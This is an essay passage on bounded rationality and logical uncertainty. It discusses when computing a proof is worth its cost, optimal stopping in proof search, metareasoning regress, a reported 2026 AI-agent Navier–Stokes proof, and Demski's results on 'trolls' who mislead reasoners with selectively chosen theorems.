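If rationality requires logical omniscience, no one is fully rational, but each theorem a person learns brings them closer. Hacking's approach instead lets people treat as possible anything their own thinking has not ruled out, so it seems to give them no reason to think at all. Pettigrew calls this the worry about logical sloth.

Pettigrew's reply, which he traces to Hacking, combines Good's theorem with the effort that reasoning takes. People who have not worked something out may be coherent, but they were irrational not to do the reasoning if it would have improved their decisions enough to outweigh the effort. Pettigrew also doesn't have to draw a line between blatant contradictions, which no rational person may believe, and subtle ones, which a rational person might. Other accounts need such a line and have trouble placing it. On his account,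 the main difference is that blatant contradictions take less effort to find.

Good's original theorem requires a credence in each possibility, but the agents Pettigrew describes often don't have one. He therefore applies the theorem to every set of weights on the agent's personal possibilities that reproduces its credences. Free information never lowers expected utility under any of these sets, but the size of the gain can depend on the set. The agent must do the reasoning if the gain exceeds the cost under every set.

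Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B, knows of no connection between them, and has no credence in "A and B". It can pay $80 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true, which it would now decline. A calculation would show whether A and B are both true. If they are, the agent will buy the bet and gain $20. If they are not, its credence in A will fall and it will still decline. Its credences in A and B allow any probability from 0.3 to 0.6 that both are true, so the calculation is worth between $6 and $12. The agent must calculate if the calculation costs less than $6, and must not if it costs more than $12. If the cost is between $6 and $12, the agent's credences don't determine what it should do.

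Pettigrew's reply gives us grounds to criticise people who can see that thinking would help them but don't bother. It is much weaker against overconfident people, because the gain from thinking depends on the agent's own credences. Suppose someone in Savage's position is 95% sure that the digit is 4 because he dreamed it. He values a guess at $9.50, so computing the digit is worth only 50 cents to him, and he should not compute it at a cost of $1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in each digit should pay the dollar. Under this rule, the dreamer can skip a check that he needs more than the other person does. Personal Probabilism also permits his credences, so to criticise him we need a separate standard for credences before a proof.

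### Value apart from any decision

People may want to know whether a theorem is true even when nothing practical depends on it. Pettigrew gives a version of Good's theorem for this case, in which the agent minimises the expected inaccuracy of its credences instead of maximising utility. An agent that conditionalises never expects free information to make it less accurate, and expects to become more accurate if any of the possible answers would change its credences.

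If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, an agent with credence p in a statement expects an inaccuracy of p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p², or p(1 − p). A proof or refutation that makes the agent certain reduces this to zero, so the expected improvement is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. To compare this improvement with the cost of computing, the agent must put a price on inaccuracy. At $100 per unit, it should pay up to $25 to settle a statement in which its credence is 0.5, and up to 99 cents if its credence is 0.99.

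Mathematicians must want more from a proof than accuracy. Gowers (2023) writes that mathematicians are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, although they had no proof. If only accuracy mattered, someone with a credence of 0.99 in the conjecture should be willing to use about 25 times as much computation to learn whether some remote digit of pi is odd as to settle the conjecture, but hardly any mathematician would. We could give more weight to accuracy about important statements, but we would then have to explain what makes them important.

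A proof can be worth computing for the understanding it provides. Suppose a completely reliable source offered to tell a mathematician whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, without giving reasons. Her credence would become as accurate as a proof could make it, but she would probably still want the proof, because it might show why the conjecture holds or introduce a method that works on other problems. The extra value she places on the proof measures what she expects to learn from it besides the answer. That value would be close to zero for a trial division showing that a large number is prime, and it might be only slightly higher for a long proof that nobody can follow.

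A proof's value also depends on how often its answer will be used, since an agent can keep the answer and apply it to later decisions. The programmer with a credence of 0.99 gains $90 from a proof if she makes her choice once. If she will make 50 such choices and wouldn't otherwise discover an error, the proof is worth $4,500. Small doubts also add up when people build arguments on unproved statements. If an argument relies on 100 unrelated conjectures, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. So a statement that many later results depend on can be worth proving even if the doubt about it is too small to matter in any single decision.

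### Theorems with a price tag

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted in *Theorems for a Price* (1993) that his colleagues would start openly weighing the cost of computing a proof. He imagined a paper from around 2100 whose abstract reports that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that $10 billion would be enough to settle it completely. He thought mathematicians could rely on such a result as long as they stated its price. If one statement would cost p to prove in full and another would cost q, a theorem deduced from both would have a price of p + q.

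Zeilberger based the forecast on his work with Herbert Wilf on identities, which are equations that hold for all values of their variables. Their method proves an identity by showing that a system of linear equations has a solution. Solving the system can take too much time and memory if the equations contain symbols, but replacing the symbols with particular numbers makes it much easier. The system has more equations than unknowns, so it is unlikely to have a solution by chance. If it has one for several choices of numbers, the identity is very probably true. Zeilberger thought that paying for absolute certainty after that would waste money, unless the identity was known to imply the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time.

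He is right about many such identities by the cost rule. In the Goldbach example, paying $10 billion to remove a doubt of one in 100,000 makes sense as protection against error only if relying on a false conjecture would cost at least $1 quadrillion ($10 billion / 0.00001). Anyone who paid that much would have to be doing it to gain understanding or methods.

Stating the price and the probability is harder for Goldbach's conjecture than for an identity. With enough time and memory, Wilf and Zeilberger's method is sure to settle an identity of the right kind, so a mathematician can estimate the cost. When Zeilberger wrote, no known method was sure to settle Goldbach's conjecture at any price. The probability is also hard to justify without a limit on how often a false statement would pass the tests, and MacFie notes that semi-rigorous proofs of this sort would be inherently subjective. A smaller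 flaw in Zeilberger's rule for adding prices is that p + q counts the cost of proving an identity twice if both statements depend on the same unproved one.

Other mathematicians doubted that the change was coming. In his exchange with Zeilberger, *Theorems for a price*, George Andrews, who used the method himself, saw "not one scintilla of evidence" for the change in Zeilberger's results. He asked for identities that a computer had discovered, that mattered outside the study of identities, and that were too complicated for the method to prove. Zeilberger didn't retreat, and in *Opinion 141* he predicts that within fifty years mathematicians will have fully rigorous proofs only for "relatively trivial statements", including, in his view, Fermat's last theorem.

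A fully rigorous proof from September 2026 had a price of the kind Zeilberger imagined. The Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents working at once proved in 88 hours that they can, and that writing and checking a formal version took another 17 hours. Zeilberger had expected certainty to require a much longer computation, but here it did not. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", so the prize alone would not have justified the computation. OpenAI did not intend to claim the prize, and said it published the result to report on the progress of its models. Its researcher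 Noam Brown told The New York Times, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, that the costs of running AI tend to fall, which gives anyone who doesn't need an answer yet a reason to wait. Unlike the price in Zeilberger's abstract, this one became known only after the work was done. OpenAI had started agents on several open problems and moved them to Navier–Stokes when it began to look the most promising. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes.

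## How does an agent decide when to stop computing?

The bettor in Hacking's binary arithmetic example knew how many inferences he needed, so he could decide once whether to make them. An agent searching for a proof usually doesn't know how long the search will take or whether a proof exists. Each step gives some evidence about both, so the agent has to decide after each step whether to continue.

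Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.8 that a statement has a proof. If a proof exists, each hour of searching has a 0.1 chance of finding it, however long the search has already lasted. The agent gains 100 units of utility from having the proof and loses 2 for each hour of searching. When its credence that a proof exists is p, the expected gain from the next hour is 0.1 × 100 × p = 10p, which exceeds the loss of 2 as long as p is above 0.2.

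Each hour of searching without finding a proof lowers the agent's credence that one exists. The odds that a proof exists start at 4 to 1. An hour's search has a 90% chance of failing if there is a proof and is certain to fail if there isn't, so each failed hour multiplies those odds by 0.9.

| Fruitless hours so far | Credence that there is a proof | Expected gain from the next hour | Cost of the next hour |
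|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 5.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 26 | 0.205 | 2.05 | 2 |
| 27 | 0.189 | 1.89 | 2 |

The agent should search for a 27th hour and stop if that fails too. It will find a proof about 75% of the time and search for about 13 hours on average, for an expected net gain of 49.5. If it planned to give up after 10 hours, it would expect to gain only 37.7. If it never gave up, it would have a one in five chance of searching forever. An agent that stops after 27 hours has already spent 54, but that doesn't affect its decision. It stops because its credence that there is a proof has fallen to 0.19, which is too low to justify another hour.

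The agent only had to look one hour ahead because its credence keeps falling until it finds a proof. Once the next hour is not worth spending, no later hour will be either. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove a general version of this in *Selecting Computations*. They treat the choice among computations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The state is the list of results so far, and in each state the agent either runs another computation or stops and acts. If an agent that looks only one step ahead would stop now, and would also stop in every state it could reach by computing further, then stopping now is the best policy.

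The condition fails if the early steps gain nothing by themselves. Suppose the agent has to spend ten hours learning a technique before it can start the search above. If it looks only one hour ahead, it expects to lose 2 and gain nothing, so it never begins. But over the ten hours it loses 20 and can then start a search worth 49.5, so the whole plan is worth 29.5.

### Searching for a counterexample

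In other searches, failure makes the agent more confident. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, studied a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by looking for a counterexample, an assignment of "true" and "false" that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Finding one shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, and searching every assignment without finding one proves that it does.

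They chose this method because it lets the program measure its progress, which a program that keeps deriving new consequences can't easily do.

1. The program rewrites the premises and the denial of the conclusion as a list of clauses, each offering a few alternatives, such as "p or not-q or r".
2. A path picks one alternative from each clause. It is closed if it includes both a statement and its negation, and otherwise it is open and gives a counterexample.
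3. When the first few choices on a path already contradict each other, the program closes every path that begins with them and adds these to the share it has searched.

Twenty clauses with three alternatives each give 3²⁰ paths, about 3.5 billion. A contradiction among the first five choices rules out every path that begins with those choices, which is 3¹⁵ paths, about 14 million.

Let p be the agent's starting credence that the conclusion follows. Let m be the chance that the search would have found no counterexample by now if the conclusion does not follow. If it does follow, the search was certain to find none, so the agent's credence becomes p/(p + m(1 − p)).

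Horvitz and Klein measured both numbers by running the program on 750 random problems of this size. Of these, 30% had no counterexample, so p is 0.3 for a new problem of the same kind. Among the rest, the program had a 20% chance of searching 40% of the paths without finding a counterexample, so at that point the credence that the conclusion follows is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.68. A heuristic that reordered the alternatives within each clause helped the program find counterexamples sooner. The 20% fell to 8%, so searching 40% of the paths without finding a counterexample was stronger evidence for the conclusion and raised the credence to 0.84.

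Few credences in unproved statements have such a good basis, because m is usually a guess. But Horvitz and Klein had this basis only because they could generate hundreds of similar problems and solve them all. The problems were also easy because they used only four different letters, so a 16-row truth table would have settled any of them. In first-order logic, the search space can keep growing while the program works, so the program can't calculate what share of it remains. Horvitz and Klein suggest estimating the size of the space instead, but leave this for future research.

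### Acting before the proof is finished

An agent may not need to finish the search. Suppose relying on the conclusion gains $100 if it follows and loses $300 if it doesn't, while doing nothing gains $0. The agent should rely on the conclusion only if its credence that it follows is above 0.75. After searching 40% of the paths without the heuristic, its credence is 0.68, so if it had to act now, it would do nothing.

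Suppose the agent could pay $10 to search further, so that the search would miss the counterexample in only 5% of the problems that have one, instead of 20%. It would have a 24% chance of finding a counterexample, in which case it would do nothing. Otherwise its credence would rise to about 0.90, and relying on the conclusion would be worth about $58. The extra search is therefore worth 0.76 × 58, or about $44, well above its cost. Finishing the proof after that would remove the remaining 10% risk of losing $300, which would be worth about $31. If finishing cost $35, the agent should act without a proof.

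If the agent looked only one path ahead, it would stop at a credence of 0.68. Checking one more path can't raise that to 0.75, and finding a counterexample would leave the agent doing nothing, which it would do anyway, so the next path has no value by itself. Horvitz and Klein therefore also give a formula for the value of a longer stretch of search, which averages over all the points at which the program might find a counterexample.

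### What the best plan can look like

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop computing too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever such an agent would compute again, the best policy would too, though it might run a different computation.

One of their examples shows how this happens, and also that the best plan may have no maximum length. An agent has to choose between two options. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers these rates equally likely. Simulating the second option can be worthwhile. Each simulated success doubles the odds that its rate is two thirds, and each failure halves them.

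Suppose a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.006. The best plan is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average and has a net value of 0.028. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops after one simulation, because the opposite result next time would only make it indifferent between the options. Its plan has a net value of 0.022. Under the best plan, the first two simulations have a 4/9 chance of cancelling out, which returns the agent to where it started, and this could happen any number of times. (Hay and colleagues give this chance as 1/3, but a success and a failure can come in either order, with probability 2/9 each.)

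The average number of simulations does have a limit, because a sensible agent never expects to lose more utility by computing than perfect information would add. Here, knowing the true rate would add 1/12, or about 0.083, so no sensible plan takes more than about 14 simulations on average. Some problems also have a maximum. If the uncertain option's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each simulation reduces utility by 0.001, the best plan never takes more than 247 simulations.

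An agent with several computations available has to choose which to run first. Another example from Hay and colleagues shows that this choice can depend on an option that none of the computations evaluates. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent already knows what option C is worth. It can compute the exact value of A or B, and each computation subtracts 0.2 from its payoff.

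| | C is worth 0 | C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Investigate A first | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Investigate B first | 1.01 | 1.20 |

When C is worth 1, the agent has a good alternative if B turns out badly, so it becomes better to investigate B first. An agent therefore can't always find the best computation by giving each one a score that depends only on the option it concerns. Such scores do work, under standard assumptions, in bandit problems, which are modelled on a gambler choosing among slot machines. But the gambler wins or loses on every pull, whereas a simulation usually takes the same amount of computing however bad the simulated option is. Hay and colleagues' rules for choosing simulations outperformed a standard bandit rule in single decisions and in the board game Go.

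Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from running it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for the computation used by the whole sequence. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value. Under this definition, the first hour spent learning the proof technique is valuable because of the search that follows. An agent that looked only one step ahead would miss that value.

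To decide whether to stop, the agent has to know the best way to continue, which is what it was trying to work out. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that calculating the value of continuing is intractable in general. It describes ways to approximate this value, such as looking one step ahead or dividing the problem into smaller ones that each compare one action with its best alternative.

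### Calculate, simulate or check first

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, works through a choice between methods of calculation, which he based on an example of Hacking's. A scientist has to tell the authorities whether a road will be icy, so they can decide whether to spread chemicals that harm the environment. Reporting ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if not. Reporting no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if not. The scientist's credence in ice is 0.5, so without calculation the best choice is to report ice, with an expected utility of −2.5.

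She has a probabilistic model of the road. An exact calculation costs 2.5 and gives a 90% reliable answer, but has a 60% chance of never finishing. A simulation also costs 2.5 and always gives an answer, with 75% reliability. She can first find out whether the exact calculation is feasible, at a cost of 1. In each case, "ice" and "no ice" are equally likely answers.

1. If a simulation predicts ice, reporting ice is worth 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20 = 6.25. If it predicts no ice, reporting that is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 1.25. The average is 3.75, so simulating has a net value of 1.25.
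2. The same calculation at 90% reliability gives 11.5 and 6.5, with an average of 9. If the exact calculation doesn't finish, she reports ice for −2.5. Attempting it therefore has a net value of 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 2.5 − 2.5 = −0.4.
3. If she checks first, she has a 40% chance of learning that the exact calculation is feasible, in which case it is worth 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. Otherwise she simulates, for 1.25. Checking first therefore has a net value of 0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 1.25 − 1 = 2.35.

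Icard gives −1.125 for simulating and 0.825 for checking first, but neither figure follows from his inputs. Even if −1.125 were right, checking first would come to 0.925. The correct figures still support his main conclusion, that the scientist should check first, and they increase its advantage over acting at once. But they reverse his ranking of the other two methods, making simulating better than attempting the exact calculation.

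She could also attempt the exact calculation and simulate only if it fails. Icard doesn't calculate the value of this strategy, but his inputs give a net value of 1.85. Checking first would spare her a failed attempt in 60% of cases. Each failed attempt lowers the net value by 2.5, so the check is worth 1.5 compared with this strategy. Metareasoning such as this check can be valued like any other computation, so she should check first if doing so lowers the net value by less than 1.5.

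### Does deciding how to think lead to a regress?

It also took thought for the scientist to work out that checking first was the best strategy. She could have asked whether working it out was worth the time, and then whether asking that question was worth the time. In 1954, Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

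Hacking considered the objection that the resources spent on thinking about thinking must add up to a large amount. He replied that we can stop counting them at some level. For example, someone may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding to have a computer run a simulation instead of an exact calculation, and the computer then runs for hours. Practical estimates of the resources used are accurate only to within one or two per cent, so the ten minutes can be ignored. But as Icard points out, Hacking gives no reason to think that the last level will always require so little.

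Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider programs whose answers improve steadily the longer they run. Suppose an answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, and each second of delay reduces that value by c. The program should stop when the value gained by running a moment longer equals the value lost to delay, which happens after ln(k/c)/k seconds. If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, it should run for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If c is 0.08 instead, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, for a net value of 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allow a hundredth of a second for working out the stopping time, which reduces the net value by only 0.0004 in the first case. However, this assumes that the program already knows k and c, and estimating them could take much longer.

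They also consider planning that makes the main calculation faster. To minimise the total time, the agent should plan until one more minute of planning would save only one minute of calculation. Suppose t minutes of planning reduce a 100-minute calculation to 100/(1 + t) minutes. The agent should then plan for nine minutes and calculate for ten, so planning takes nearly half of the total time, which is too much to ignore. But if the agent has the formula, working out that it should plan for nine minutes takes very little time.

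Even the last level can take a lot of computation. In the problem where the best plan never takes more than 247 simulations, one way to find that plan is to work out what to do after each of the about 31,000 possible combinations of successes and failures. If each simulation runs for an hour, the planning takes little computation by comparison, but if a simulation is a single step of arithmetic, the agent would do better to follow a rougher rule.

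### Is it consistent to assume the best procedure?

Some economists objected to these models for a different reason. The models assume that an agent can find the best procedure for choosing an action, even when finding the best action is too hard for it. Lipman (1991) answers this objection in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and a prize worth $200 if a certain 500-digit number is composite and nothing if it is prime. The agent knows this rule but doesn't know which option is worth more.

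Lipman starts with these two actions and adds every procedure for choosing between them, such as testing the number on a calculator. The agent may not know how long the test will take or whether the calculator can handle it, so Lipman adds this uncertainty to the model. He then adds the procedures for resolving it, the uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. The regress would be harmless if this process eventually reached a set of options that needed no additions. The agent's options would then include every way of resolving its doubts, and the model would include all its doubts about those options.

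Lipman proves that there is always such a set, provided there is a limit, which can be infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate with one computation. Adding levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on may not be enough to reach the set. For example, a procedure might use a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. That procedure doesn't belong to any numbered level, so Lipman adds all such procedures and continues the construction beyond the infinite sequence. The numbered levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and there are fixed, finite limits on the number of steps and on how many aspects each computation can investigate. A computer with a deadline could meet these conditions.

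Only the person building the model goes through these levels. The agent just chooses whichever option seems best to it, and Lipman argues that we could not sensibly assume anything else. We can therefore consistently suppose that an agent with limited rationality chooses the procedure it considers best.

However, the agent's opinion of its options can be badly wrong. An agent could fit the model and still take the $100 without testing the 500-digit number, because a dream convinced it that the number is prime. Lipman's proof also doesn't show how to construct the final set of options, or how an agent's opinions arise from the facts of its problem. In a later article, Lipman (1999) models bounded agents as not logically omniscient, and derives the states they consider possible from their preferences. An economist can use this to infer an agent's view of a problem from its choices, but the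 agent can't use it to judge whether that view is reasonable. MacFie avoids the regress by assuming that the person comparing methods can always analyse them fully, which he acknowledges is false.

### Stopping without deciding to stop

A further worry is that thinking could never begin if an agent first had to decide, by thinking, whether to think. Icard traces this to three claims that can't all be true:

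- An agent can consult its decision theory in any situation.
- Consulting the theory is a form of deliberation.
- In some situations, the theory recommends not deliberating at all.

For example, a driver approaching a fork at top speed should choose a road immediately. If she had to consult the theory to learn this, she would already be deliberating, which the theory advises against. Icard rejects the first claim and therefore allows that an agent can sometimes act, or start thinking, without having decided to.

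Someone designing a driverless car can still use the theory to work out in advance when the car should choose a road without further calculation. The driver can use it afterwards to judge whether she thought for too long, and do better next time. When an agent has time to use the theory during a decision, it helps only with computations the agent knows how to do. Adding "compute the digit" to the options of Savage's bettor doesn't help him if he doesn't know a method for computing it.

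Icard suggests that people have a simple monitor that selects either thinking or acting based on a few cues, such as how much is at stake. It works like a reflex and runs again after each step of thought. When it selects thinking, the person can think about anything, including how best to think about the problem. They can therefore think about their own thinking at as many levels as seem useful, without a separate decision to begin each one. Icard leaves testing how well such an agent would perform to future work.

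Icard tested a simpler rule on randomly generated decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 100. In each problem, a computer program could draw samples from a model of its situation before choosing, but each sample reduced its payoff. Some programs always drew the same number of samples. Another drew 1, 2, 4, 9 or 15, depending only on the size of the deduction per sample. Over 100,000 runs, the best fixed numbers, two and three, both gave an average payoff of 67.4 after deductions. The flexible program averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted the equivalent of an extra sample each time it used its rule. Without that extra deduction, it averaged 70.6. The rule improved the average result without calculating the value of another sample or whether using the rule was worthwhile.

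Fixed rules have also worked on a harder problem. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, wrote a program for the board game Othello that estimates how useful each possible search step would be and takes the most useful one first. It estimates only one step ahead, which Russell and Wefald show is not justified in general, but this keeps the computation needed to choose steps low. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves it can show are irrelevant, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. In later tests that Icard cites, their algorithm was thirteen times as efficient as alpha-beta search.

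These results suggest that an agent can benefit from metareasoning without solving the whole problem of how to think. The designer does most of the work of finding a good rule once, and the agent can then use it for many decisions. But a rule that works well on average can still fail on an unusual problem. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead would never spend ten hours learning a new proof technique, however valuable the proof might be.

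## Can learning more theorems leave an agent worse off?

By Good's theorem, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as calculated from its own credences, if certain assumptions hold. Skyrms sets out these assumptions, and each of them can fail. When they all hold, it seems that an agent should accept every theorem it can get for free.

The proof assumes that getting the information doesn't change the agent's situation. Skyrms takes a counterexample from a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello checks that the match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

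The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalise and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes would do better not to look. So would a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Bounded agents have milder versions of this problem. A programmer may learn that an algorithm is correct for inputs below a million, forget the limit and use the algorithm on larger inputs. If she thinks this is likely enough, she has a reason not to learn the theorem.

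Learning can also change how other people behave. Suppose one person will receive $100 if a remote digit of pi is even, and another will receive it if the digit is odd. Both dislike risk and value an amount of money at its square root, so an even chance of $100 is worth 5 to each of them, while a certain $50 is worth about 7.1. They should therefore agree to split the money. But if one of them computes the digit first and the other knows this, the other will refuse to split, because the one who computed it would offer to share only if she had lost. The computation makes both worse off in expectation, even if it is free.

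Skyrms gives another example based on Newcomb's problem. A psychological test has predicted whether someone will take only an opaque box or also a transparent box with $1,000 in it. The opaque box contains $1 million if the test predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The test is right 90% of the time, whichever they choose. Evidential decision theory values an act by what someone should expect on learning that they will do it, so taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. The experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, and the test is just as accurate for people who look. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, to get the extra $1,000. Looking lowers their expectation from $900,000 to $101,000, so on this theory they should refuse. Someone who counts only what an act causes would take both boxes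 anyway, so looking does them no harm.

### Misled by true theorems

In Good's proof, the agent hears the answer to a question whatever that answer is. If someone else chooses which theorems the agent hears, those theorems can mislead it even though they are true.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 in a conjecture A and in a statement B, and treats the two as independent. It then sees a proof that A implies B and conditionalises on this, read as "not both A and not-B". This removes the possibility that A is true and B is false, which had a credence of 1/4. The remaining credences add up to 3/4, of which A has 1/4, so the credence in A falls to 1/3. A second theorem of this kind, with a new B, lowers it to 1/5, and a third lowers it to 1/9. Each theorem halves the odds on A, so after ten of them the agent's credence in A is 1/1,025, even though A may be true.

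Each step would be reasonable if the agent had asked whether A implies B and was going to hear the answer either way. It would have had a 3/4 chance of learning the implication, which lowers its credence in A to 1/3, and a 1/4 chance of learning that A is true and B false, which raises it to 1. The average, weighted by those chances, is 1/2, the credence it started with. But someone who wants to lower the agent's credence in A can choose a B that is itself a theorem. "A implies B" then holds whether or not A is true, so the agent had no chance of hearing the other answer.

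The agent can lose money this way whether or not A is true. At a credence of 1/9, it will sell for $11.11 a bet that pays $100 if A is true. The buyer then shows it six theorems of the form "not-A implies C", each of which doubles its odds on A, until its credence is 8/9. It will now buy the bet back for $88.89, losing $77.78.

The researcher Abram Demski calls someone who selects truths like this a troll. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he shows that the problem affects any agent whose credences are computable by a program, obey the probability axioms for "and", "or" and "not", and are above 0 for every theorem. If such an agent's credence in A is strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can move that credence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, as many times as the troll likes. The proof, mainly by Scott Garrabrant, works as follows.

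1. To lower the credence in A, the troll needs a theorem B in which the agent's credence given A is at most 1/2.
2. Suppose there were no such B. Given A, the agent's credence would then be above 1/2 in every theorem and below 1/2 in every refutable statement. A program could use these credences to separate the theorems from the refutable statements, while giving some answer for every sentence. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so there must be such a B.
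3. Because B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too. Conditionalising on it at least halves the odds on A.
4. The agent's new credences meet the same conditions, so the troll can repeat the process. To raise the credence in A, it does the same with not-A.

Demski gives a real example of one such step. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, according to which one could in principle divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may make people doubt the axiom. That seems reasonable if they came across the result in the ordinary course of study, but less so if an opponent of the axiom picked out its strangest consequences to show them.

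Demski worries more about an agent misleading itself than about hostile people, because the agent's own search may produce theorems in a bad order. For example, a mathematician who hopes to refute A will spend her time deriving consequences from it. If she never reaches a contradiction, she ends up with the same kind of list a troll would have given her. A reader of Demski's post suggested following each theorem of the form "A implies B" with one of the form "not-A implies C". In the example above, this would return the agent's credence to 1/2 each time. But this works only if the two theorems surprise the agent equally, which the agent can't generally arrange.

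### Taking account of how a theorem was chosen

Demski's *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* shows that learning how the troll behaves doesn't protect an agent that still conditionalises only on each theorem being provable. Suppose arithmetic can neither prove nor refute A, and the troll goes through every theorem B in some simple order and shows the agent that A implies B. If A were refutable, it would imply everything, so each of these implications would be certain to be provable. If A is not refutable, the agent can't be certain in advance that they all are. To keep its credence in A above 0, the agent would have to keep its credence that they are all provable above 0, and no computable credences of this kind can do that. The troll therefore drives the agent's credence in A towards 0, and the agent is safe only from theorems it has already proved, even if it has far more computing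 power and can predict the order.

The agent does better if it updates on having been shown the theorem. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things, such as that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. But he would have found something favourable to say about an empty box too, so a buyer who hears these facts from him has weaker evidence than one who learned them by inspecting the box.

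Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the person showing it theorems about A is a troll, who would produce an implication whether or not A was true. Otherwise the person picks each B without knowing whether A implies it, and reports the answer honestly. If A is false, both will report an implication every time. If A is true, the troll still will, but the honest person has only a 1/2 chance of doing so for each B. After n implications, the odds on A are therefore multiplied by 0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ. The first implication lowers the agent's credence from 0.5 to about 0.35, and no number of them can lower it below about 0.09. If the agent began 90% sure that it was dealing with a troll, its credence would never fall below 0.47.

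This calculation assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the person's motives from the particular choice of B. A real troll could mix in some harmless theorems to seem honest. The agent also needs a similar model of its own search, since its search can mislead it too. Demski mentions this remedy but writes that he had not found a good way to model the selection.

### A prior that no order can defeat

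Sam Eisenstat found a simple model of selection that limits every troll. As Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, the agent gives each sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding to 1. It reasons as if somebody were announcing true sentences by drawing them at random according to these weights, skipping any that contradict earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Its credence in A is the probability that A will eventually be announced. When it sees a theorem, it conditionalises on that theorem being the next sentence announced, and not only on its being true.

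Suppose A and not-A each have a weight of 0.1, while B and not-B each have a weight of 0.05. If we ignore other sentences that bear on A and B, the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in A. It then learns that A implies B, so an announcement of not-B would now rule out A. Of the four sentences, A has a 1/3 chance of coming up first. B has a 1/6 chance of coming up first, and A and not-A would then be equally likely, which adds 1/12 to the credence in A. The total is 1/3 + 1/12, or about 0.42, whereas conditionalising on the implication alone would give 1/3.

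Further theorems can give A more ways to fail, but as long as nothing has ruled A out, they can't push the agent's credence in it below 0.1, because A always has at least that chance of being the next sentence announced. By the same reasoning, the credence can't rise above 0.9 while not-A remains possible. Eisenstat also proved that every credence converges to a value that depends on which sentences are eventually announced but not on their order.

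This protection is weak for most statements. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's cartoon version of the result, objected that the weights have to add up to 1, so only a few statements can have large ones. To keep its credence in a statement between 0.01 and 0.99, the agent has to give the statement and its negation weights of at least 0.01 each, which it can do for at most 50 statements. A troll could move its credence in any of the others over almost the whole range, though not forever.

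Eisenstat's agent also never learns how theorems are really chosen. After a thousand theorems that all count against A, it still expects the next sentence to be a random draw with the same weights. This fixed assumption protects the agent, but it also prevents it from noticing useful patterns in what it has proved.

Demski still regards logical induction as the best theory of logical uncertainty. In this theory, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, a market sets prices for logical sentences. A logical inductor does not conditionalise on theorems, so the proof about trolls doesn't apply to it. No troll can make its prices swing forever, because they converge whatever order the theorems arrive in. But convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, and a troll could still mislead the inductor for a very long time.

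### A bet on a digit of pi

An agent may do better not to know a theorem when other people's behaviour depends on how it would respond, even if nobody misleads it. Suppose a reliable predictor makes an offer about a remote digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor will pay $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid $100 if the digit had been odd. If it is odd, the predictor asks for the $100 and gives nothing in return.

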